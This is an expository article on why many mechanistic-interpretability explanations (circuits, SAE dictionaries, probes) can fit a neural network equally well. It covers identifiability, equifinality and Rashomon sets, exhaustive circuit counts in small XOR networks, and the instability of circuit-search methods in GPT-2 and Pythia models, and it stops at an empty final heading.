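# When many explanations of a model's internals fit equally well: choosing among them and reporting across them

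## What it means for several explanations to fit equally well

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network while it runs and propose an explanation, which is a claim about which parts produce some behaviour and what those parts compute. They then test the claim, mostly by interfering with the network and watching the output. Often, more than one explanation passes such a test. Some of these are the same claim in different words, while others are clearly different accounts of how the network works. Hydrologists had the same problem with models of rivers, and statisticians with prediction models, so the vocabulary comes from several fields.

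### Kinds of explanation and their scores

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Activations are the numbers these components output for a given input. For example, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", each head produces its own activations at every token, and the model predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and use it as a standard test case.

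A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that a researcher credits with a behaviour. A small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that has read A B C A B and should predict C. Two heads are enough to do this in a small two-layer model. An early head copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C also holds a trace of B. At the second B, a later head searches for that trace, finds it at the position of C and raises C's score.

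Researchers score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour. They usually test this by ablation, replacing a component's activation with another value (zero, an average, or the value from a different input) and seeing how the output changes. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and ablating the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary. If the full network answers 90% of prompts correctly and the circuit alone answers 81%, its sufficiency is 0.9. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, circuit error, which is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different answers.

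Replacing a component's activation with its value from another input is called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into three runs. A clean run stores the activations on the original prompt. A corrupted run uses an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal. In the third run, the researcher replaces one component's activation in one of these runs with its activation from the other. The resulting score depends on the replacement value. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

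A feature dictionary explains activations rather than a behaviour. It is a list of directions whose sparse combinations (a few directions at a time, out of thousands) reconstruct the activation vectors at some point in the network. Researchers usually learn it with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that encodes an activation vector $h$ as a longer and mostly empty vector $z$ and then decodes $z$ back into an approximation $D(z)$. Training minimises

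$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the use of many entries at once. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. One latent might switch on for the word "bank", for example. Besides reconstruction error, researchers report loss recovery: they put $D(z)$ in place of $h$, let the network carry on, and measure how much of its predictive performance survives.

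A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, and its score is its accuracy on examples held back from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of averaging the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, over each sentence of a film review and training a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes at every layer comfortably beat guessing, but they did not beat probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights by a statistically detectable margin. Even a probe that does beat the random-weight probes shows only that the information can be decoded. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not establish that the model uses the information.

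### Identifiability, equifinality and the Rashomon set

The term "identifiability" comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine its parameters uniquely (the usual reference is Rothenberg, 1971). Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this into symbols. Let $\mu$ be the mix of questions that the researcher asks about a network $\mathfrak{C}$, including questions of the form "what happens if this activation is forced to 1?" Let $q(\mathfrak{C})$ be the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ the distance between the two. The error of an explanation is then

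$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

and the task is identifiable when one explanation alone attains the lowest error, leaving aside differences that the researcher has agreed beforehand to ignore.

A toy network shows how this fails. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keep $A$ and set $B$ to zero, and the output still equals $X$; the same holds the other way round. So three circuits have zero error on ordinary inputs. A preference for the smallest circuit removes only the one that contains both nodes, and no rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can choose between the remaining two, because exchanging the nodes leaves the network as it was. What does help is to force a node to a value it would not have taken:

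| | Ordinary inputs | $A$ forced to 1, $X = 0$ | $B$ forced to 1, $X = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ and $B$ | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

With the extra questions, only the circuit containing both nodes matches the network on every question. So identifiability depends on the questions as well as the network. It was obvious which questions to add in the toy case, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

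Hydrologists use the word equifinality when many different models fit the same data acceptably. Geomorphologists had long used it to mean that similar landforms can arise from different processes and histories, Ludwig von Bertalanffy used it in his *General System Theory* (1968), and Keith Beven adopted it for environmental modelling in 1993. Someone who fits a model of rainfall and runoff to a river's flow record tends to find acceptable fits scattered widely over the possible parameter values. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) explains that he wanted a separate word because modellers who spoke of non-uniqueness generally meant an obstacle to finding the best model, which they took to be the true one. He makes the stronger claim that, given the usual limits on data, nobody should assume that a single correct representation can be found.

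The Rashomon effect is the statistician Leo Breiman's name, from 2001, for the existence of many different models that perform well on one prediction task, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts. He took it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a set with a definite boundary. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, a loss $L$ and a margin $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is

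$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\},$$

where $Z$ stands for the data. If the reference model has a loss of 0.20 and the margin is 0.01, every model with a loss of at most 0.21 belongs.

These definitions set different standards for a tie. Strict identifiability fails only when two explanations share exactly the lowest error, which does happen in networks small enough to search completely. A Rashomon set includes every explanation whose error is within a given margin of a reference. Under equifinality, explanations tie when the evidence gives no good reason to reject any of them, even if some score a little worse. Equifinality is the sensible reading of "equally well" for large networks, because a circuit that reproduces 97% of a model's answers hardly refutes one that reproduces 96%. It does require researchers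 to set limits of acceptability before they look at the candidates.

### Many networks, or many explanations of one

Breiman's effect concerns trained models. Training one architecture twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples, typically produces two different networks with nearly identical accuracy, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. The networks can also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty recurrent networks learned to track whether a binary sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones, and all thirty reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts don't conflict, because each describes a different network.

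An auditor usually receives one network with fixed weights from the developer, but several explanations can still fit it equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. From here on, the subject is this second kind of multiplicity, many explanations of one trained network. Ideas from the study of Rashomon sets still apply, with explanations replacing models and unfaithfulness replacing loss.

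*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. For probes and SAEs, the main problem is underspecification, which means there is too little data to determine which of the many classifiers or dictionaries that fit is the right one. The remedy is to narrow the class of explanations that count. For circuits, the main problem is overdetermination, which means the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient alone, like $A$ and $B$ above. Narrowing the class does not solve this problem, and the remedy is more varied interventions.

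### When two explanations disagree, and when they only seem to

Two explanations that look different may be the same one written differently. For example, reordering the latents of a feature dictionary, or doubling the length of a direction and halving its coefficient, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Such variants differ only in notation, so they should not be counted as separate explanations. For this reason, Barez and colleagues define identifiability for SAEs only up to reordering and rescaling. Likewise, Méloux and colleagues ignored swaps of 0 and 1 when they counted interpretations of a circuit.

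Explanations can also differ in their level of detail and all be true. A small dictionary may have one latent for "bank" where a larger one has separate latents for investment banks and river banks. "The behaviour sits in the early layers" and "the behaviour sits in the early layers, spread over many components" are compatible in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they argue that this works only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Their test case was deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote four programs that sort the list and check the result, and two that use counting to detect duplicates, then built a hundred networks for each. On a similarity scale with a maximum of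 1, the sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting programs. The four sorting programs can be treated as one explanation by someone who cares only whether the network sorts, but not by someone who cares whether it sorts upwards or downwards.

Explanations can also fit equally well while placing the same computation in different parts of the network. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of open language models, and searched for circuits separately on rare and common tokens. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but connections found only on one kind of token also helped on the others, and a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. They call the apparent division of labour between rare and common tokens phantom specialization. The same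 pipeline did detect a difference in small transformers they had trained, which demonstrably used separate components for two rules. Their result covers connections between whole components, so they could have missed a finer specialization inside a component.

Méloux and colleagues would still class two such explanations as incompatible, because they count one algorithm in two locations as two claims. Whether that is too strict depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The claim that the model copies what followed the earlier occurrence stays true if the location changes, but the claim that disabling a particular head will stop the copying may not.

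Explanations that fit equally well can also contradict each other outright. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small under thousands of defensible combinations of settings, and turned each circuit into a short statement by a fixed rule. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next (28.5%) placed it in late layers. To check whether this was another case of the same computation in two places, Mahale compared which prompts each pair of circuits got right. Agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so these circuits are not interchangeable. Some of the conflict comes from comparing large circuits with small ones, but with size held fixed, the statements for 27% of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers.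 The evidence covers one model and one task, and a network with parallel pathways could make both statements partly true, though they can't both be right about where the behaviour mainly sits.

### Why an auditor cares

"An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion", Mahale writes, and this is becoming a legal matter. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". In an invented case, a bank uses a network to screen loan applications, and the law forbids it to refuse people because of their postcode. One auditor finds a circuit that reads repayment history and, with everything else ablated, reproduces 97 of 100 test decisions. She concludes that the system complies. A second auditor finds a circuit that reads the postcode and also reproduces 97 of 100, and concludes that the system breaks the law.

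Both auditors measured correctly. The network refuses an applicant when either pathway raises a flag, and in the test applications poor repayment records and certain postcodes nearly always occur together. Testing applicants with a clean record and one of those postcodes would have revealed the second pathway, but the first auditor's score gave no reason to look for them.

Researchers have responded to this problem in three ways. Some try to find the unique explanation by tightening the criteria or adding interventions until one candidate is left. Others accept any useful explanation, meaning one that predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it, without asking whether it is the only one. The third approach is to keep every explanation that the evidence cannot reject and report across all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this for interpretability,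 and Beven recommends it for hydrology.

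## Counting every explanation in networks small enough to search

The importance of rival explanations depends partly on how common they are. A large network has far too many candidate explanations to test, but a researcher can test them all in a network of a few neurons. Méloux and colleagues did this with small multilayer perceptrons (complete networks, not parts of a transformer) that they had trained on logic functions. They counted only explanations with a perfect score, so those explanations tie exactly.

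### Two algorithms for XOR

Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates. One, called the NAND algorithm here, is (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), where NAND returns 0 only if both inputs are 1. Another, called the NOT algorithm, is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

| Inputs A, B | A OR B | A NAND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
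|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always produce the same output, but their intermediate values differ. The NAND algorithm has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its last step can't distinguish which input was on. The NOT algorithm's intermediate values distinguish those two cases but are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the two bits were facts about a loan applicant and only one were true, an auditor might well want to know whether the last step can depend on which one it was, and the two algorithms imply opposite answers.

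### Starting from a circuit

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two search orders. In the first, "where-then-what", the researcher finds a circuit and then works out what it computes. The score for the first step is circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree. XOR has only four inputs, so the error is always a multiple of a quarter.

Their XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, with 18 connections between neurons. There are at most $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ ways to keep some connections and cut the rest, few enough for a computer to check quickly. The search found 85 circuits with zero error.

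The next step is to name the logic gate that each neuron in a circuit computes. A neuron's activation is a real number, so the researcher has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1, then find a gate that matches. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation for one tiny network.

The NAND algorithm shows some of this ambiguity. Its last gate receives A OR B and A NAND B, which are never both 0, so ordinary inputs never test what the gate would do with two zeros. An AND gate would return 0, and a gate that checks whether its inputs are equal would return 1, but both descriptions are correct on all four rows of the table. The same thing can happen at any neuron whose inputs don't take every combination of values, and the number of possible explanations multiplies across neurons.

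### Starting from an algorithm

The other order, "what-then-where", begins with a proposed algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. A mapping assigns each intermediate value of the algorithm to a group of neurons. To test the mapping, the researcher picks two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and runs both the algorithm and the network on the base. Partway through, the algorithm's intermediate value $v$ is replaced by the one it has on the source, and the activations $h_S$ of the matching neurons are replaced by theirs. If the mapping is right, the two outputs should still agree. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the fraction of the tested pairs $P$ on which they do:

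$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[N\big(b;\, h_S \leftarrow h_S(s)\big) = G\big(b;\, v \leftarrow v(s)\big)\right],$$

where $N$ is the network, $G$ is the algorithm, and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), XOR gives 0 for both. In the NAND algorithm, moving the value of A OR B from the source into the base changes it from 0 to 1 while A NAND B stays at 1, so the predicted output is 1. In the NOT algorithm, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so moving either or both from the source into the base leaves the prediction at 0. IIA can therefore separate two algorithms that no input-output test could. It also settles the question about the last gate, because moving A NAND B from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives that gate two zeros.

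This test is considerably stricter than circuit error, but it did not produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 mappings that were perfect and also minimal, meaning that they used no unnecessary neurons. At least one of the two algorithms therefore fits the same six hidden neurons in 80 or more ways. A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Four of 56 formulas for XOR fitted that network, so the tests ruled out most formulas but still left more than one.

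### What changes the counts

Larger networks have more explanations. Méloux and colleagues reported two counts, and between the smallest and largest networks the median rose from 38 to 910,000 on the higher count and from 8 to 3,700 on the lower. Training one network on several logic functions at once lowered the counts, presumably because neurons that serve several outputs leave less of the network spare.

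*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up with small perceptrons on Boolean tasks, also found that wider hidden layers gave significantly more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks gave more redundancy. Training methods that push a network towards sparse weights correlated only weakly with uniqueness, though one might expect them to leave a single circuit.

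Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to classify handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. This is a lower bound for the whole network, since the earlier layers may contain more. The 159 mappings are also a lower bound, because testing a third candidate algorithm could only add to them. The 85 circuits, however, are a complete count for their network.

### How many of the ties are real

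The totals may overstate the number of different explanations, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Sun and Toneva argue more generally that circuits are never unique unless the definition requires minimality, since adding an unused variable or re-expressing a value in different coordinates always gives another one. This is a fair reason not to read the count of 85 as 85 different theories of the network.

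But it does not bring the number down to one. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* is part of a blog series that repeats the experiment on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons. It found perfect circuits that were not contained in one another, including pairs with the same number of connections arranged differently, so choosing the sparsest circuit would not have left only one.

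The series then ran further tests to choose between its two best candidates, numbered 34 and 44. Adding noise to the inputs, or stretching them well outside the training range (an input of 10 where the network had seen 1), did not clearly favour either. The candidates differed more in a copy of the network trained with almost no noise, but one circuit held up better under noise and another on stretched inputs.

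Interventions helped a little. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did when neurons were forced to other values from their normal range. Extreme values were less useful because nearly every circuit passed. This was probably because the neurons' response flattens out at both ends. Forcing extreme values on neurons outside the circuits made every candidate fail, so parts of the network that every explanation left out could still change the output.

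Testing those left-out parts separated the circuits most clearly. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treated each circuit as a single block and swapped activations between two runs of the network, either inside the block or everywhere else. Swapping inside left several circuits with perfect scores. Swapping outside tests whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour alone, and whether disturbing it spoils the behaviour. Circuit 34 scored better than every other set of neurons on both tests, but the versions of it with different connections cut all scored the same. This is one network with four hidden neurons, so the order in which the tests succeeded may not carry over to others, but the remaining tie counts against the hope that enough swapping will always leave one wiring diagram.

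### The objection that toy networks say little about large ones

XOR is an unusually weak test of a circuit. There are only 16 possible functions from two bits to one, so a circuit that computed one of them at random would match XOR one time in 16. A language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, and a researcher can test a circuit on thousands of prompts, so wrong circuits should pass by luck far less often. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds that the perceptron circuits are a different kind of object from circuits in a transformer. It treats the enumeration as evidence about superposition (a network representing more features in its activations than it has neurons), not as direct evidence about transformer circuits.

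The reply is that Méloux and colleagues asked whether the criteria researchers use guarantee a unique explanation, and one counterexample in a network of any size shows that they do not. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* similarly argues that a method that fails with full enumeration and a known right answer has failed in the easiest setting it will ever be used in. The digit classifier and the growth of the counts with network size are also evidence that ties are not limited to the smallest networks.

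I would be wrong, though, to extrapolate the trend to a language model, because the enumeration shows two opposing trends.

The width of language models raises the number of explanations, while training on many different tasks lowers it. The results from small networks don't show which effect is larger.

Later work on language models has filled part of this gap. Makou and colleagues report that circuits are still not unique in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers can also count exhaustively at this scale if they narrow the search first. For each of a set of two-step riddles, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* searched all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Among the riddles where changing all 12 neurons flipped the answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each flip it for 3 of 10 riddles in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B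 and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. These are again lower bounds, since the search ignored neurons outside the chosen 12.

In larger networks, the usual search methods can also miss explanations because they remove parts one at a time and keep only the removals that do no harm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example. Three hidden nodes each carry the input $x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, which equals $x$. Removing $v_1$ gives 0, removing $v_2$ gives $2x$, and removing $v_3$ gives 0. Every removal does harm, so the method stops and returns the whole network. It misses two small circuits that tie, since $v_1$ alone and $v_3$ alone each reproduce the output exactly.

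### When an explanation becomes unique

Ties can be remedied by asking more varied questions or by narrowing the class of explanations. Adding questions can never create more ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions cannot enlarge the set of perfect explanations.

Researchers who use IIA on larger networks usually transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and swap parts of the result, rather than mapping an algorithm's values to whole neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task achieves perfect IIA on any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer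 can still lead to any output.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof that such a map exists relies on an extreme form of overfitting, and it does not show that anyone could find the map. So they also trained maps and scored them on fresh examples. On indirect object identification, a flexible map reached 100% IIA in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Much of the test's evidential value therefore comes from limiting the maps to linear ones, but this limit assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, which the test cannot confirm.

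Other assumptions can guarantee a unique explanation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a high-level causal model from low-level observations if the system has a low-rank structure, which means roughly that many low-level variables do similar jobs and act through a few shared factors. An auditor relying on this result would need a reason to think the network has that structure.

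*Same behavior, different mechanism* approaches the problem from the experiments, and asks when a finite number of them can establish a claim about a mechanism. The answer depends on $D^*$, the information that one intervention provides, on average and under the best design, for telling the actual network apart from the nearest one in which the claim is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of experiments will do. Otherwise a procedure that is certain to confirm a true claim, with a chance of at most $\alpha$ of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

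$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, that is about 300. For the two XOR algorithms, experiments that only set the inputs and read the output have a $D^*$ of zero, and swapping internal values can make it positive.

The same study found a case where the smallest explanation is unique. It searched five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained identically except for the random seed, for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in indirect object identification. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs among its 144 heads was enough. This result depends on the pass mark, and at 0.95 some of the models needed three heads.

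## Producing rival circuits in a language model

A language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections that a circuit could keep or drop, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits, compared with $2^{18}$ in the XOR network. To find out whether a circuit has rivals, an auditor has to run a search program many times, varying some defensible choice each time. Two studies from 2026 did this at scale and disagreed about whether structurally different circuits do the same computation. Makou and colleagues concluded in June that they do, and Mahale concluded in August that they do not.

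### How the search programs choose a circuit

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that later components read. The search programs therefore treat the network as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a set of edges to keep.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge $e$ it replaces the activation passing along that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then removes the edge for good if

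$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\big) < \tau,$$

where $C$ is the current circuit, $p$ stands for the predicted probabilities of the next token, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher picks. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical. Each removal changes the network on which the program tests the next edge. If two edges can stand in for each other, the program removes whichever it reaches first and keeps the other.

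Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting each edge, for all edges at once, and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest estimates. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradients at several points between the clean and the corrupted input. Other programs learn a mask by giving every edge an adjustable weight and training the weights until as few edges as possible preserve the behaviour.

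Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already reported in 2024 that seemingly minor changes to the ablation shift faithfulness scores. Both of the 2026 studies used the software library from that work.

### What to change between runs

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

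Changes that ought to be irrelevant can greatly reduce the overlap between circuits. ACDC normally visits the attention heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that when this order varied and the threshold stayed fixed, the circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. EAP returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. Overlap also depended on the training target of a mask. The least similar pair of circuits from different random seeds had an overlap of 0.34 when a mask-learning program had to match the model's whole output distribution, and 0.06 when it only had to get the answer right.

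An auditor can also look for a rival on purpose. After finding one circuit with edge set $R$, the auditor trains a new mask with an extra penalty:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} w_e.$$

The first three terms reward a circuit that works alone, has few edges and leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task. The last term penalizes reusing old edges, where $E$ is the set of all edges and $w_e$ is roughly the chance that the new mask keeps edge $e$. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weight of each penalty.

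With this penalty, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both scored the right name higher on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined and about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of those sizes would share.

This pair is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it looks. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the second were an independent pathway, the network should still have performed the task, but it assigned the right name the higher probability on only 46% of prompts, which is about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with the second one. The pair does establish that two mostly different sets of edges can pass the same sufficiency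 test.

### Edge-level and source-level tests

The result of a sufficiency test depends on which activations the researcher leaves uncorrupted. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head 3 to head 9 and no other edge out of head 3. In an edge-level test, head 9 receives the clean output of head 3, and every other component that reads from head 3 receives a corrupted value. In a source-level test, all of these components receive the clean output, because head 3 is part of the circuit.

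Most circuit studies have used the source-level test, which is much easier to pass. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the same set of edges had an accuracy of 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. Rival circuits may therefore tie at source level because of connections that none of them contains. Auditors comparing circuits should score them at edge level.

### How much of the variation is noise

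If a program returns a different circuit on every run, the network may have many good circuits, or the program may be estimating one circuit badly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability back to the score of a single edge:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $x'$ its corrupted version, $M_e$ the activation that edge $e$ carries, and $Y$ a measure of the output such as the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A circuit for a task rests on the average of this score over many prompts. In GPT-2 small they calculated the scores exactly, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. EAP's estimates were noisier still, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

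An average over enough prompts can still be precise. But many edges near the cutoff have nearly equal averages, so a slightly different sample of prompts changes which ones are included.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and reran the search on each. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap was 0.56. It rose to 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, but these averages are not strictly comparable because one task had no paraphrased version. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

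They also varied the search settings for the instruction-tuned Llama model. On a task where the model has to complete a date range with a later year, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three in common. These circuits differed from the model on 20% and 19% of prompts respectively, so this is a fair example of a tie. In the same experiment on indirect object identification, all seven circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and differed from the model on at least 69% of prompts. None of them explains the behaviour, so their low overlap doesn't show whether rival explanations exist.

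Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More prompts or a better estimator may reduce instability, but if two circuits fit equally well, more data from the same test won't distinguish them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* further separates the kinds of variance in EAP-IG. A circuit may change with a new batch of prompts or with new wording, and a circuit that is faithful on average may still be unfaithful on many individual prompts. The paper reduces each kind of variance where that is desirable.

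However, a program's stability does not prove that its circuit is unique. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that finds circuits in image classifiers and guards against limited edits to the dataset. In 40 runs with different seeds, the overlap between any two circuits exceeded 0.95 even for the least stable image classes. All of these runs could still have missed the same rival circuit.

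### Circuits that differ but transfer

Makou and colleagues fixed the search settings and changed only the words in the prompts. In their main task, which was copying, a prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should then predict the target. They made four versions with words of different frequencies, ranging from a few occurrences per million tokens of training data to 50 to 190 per million. A fifth version, the control, mixed the four in proportion to natural frequency. They matched word length across the frequency bands because rare words tend to be longer.

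For each version, they drew three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The smallest model itself often fails the task. In the other four, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level. Removing the circuit brought accuracy close to zero in all five models.

The circuits showed only slight signs of specialisation. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Two runs on the same kind of word already produced most of the variation.

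Every circuit was then tested on words from the other bands. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% on their own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was 2 or 3 points in every model. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words probably transferred better because they were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges.

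Makou and colleagues then looked for a core of edges shared across the five versions. Edges in all five recovered 71% of circuit accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges in at least three of the five did far better, closing at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In the larger models, then, much of the accuracy comes from edges that most of the circuits contain but some lack.

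The strict core contains most of the heads one would expect. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it included every head classified as an induction head (the second of the two heads in an induction circuit).

Their measure of specialization adds a band's own edges to the strict core and compares the gain on that band with the gain elsewhere:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}.$$

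A value near 100% means the supposedly specialised edges help everywhere. The values ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where the two gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points.

In all five models, the gain on the band itself equals, to the nearest percentage point, the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Yet the paper also attributes almost none of that gap to edges unique to one band. Most likely, the added edges were all those in the circuit outside the strict core, including edges that two, three or four bands share. If so, the measure would overstate the case, because shared edges would be expected to transfer. Testing whole circuits on other bands avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

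Swapping activations supported the same conclusion. In models with more than 70 million parameters, replacing the running vector from a prompt in one band with one from a prompt in another band made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band did no better. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so the result is better evidence that the bands store the answer in the same form than that they compute it in the same way.

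### Could the tests have found a difference?

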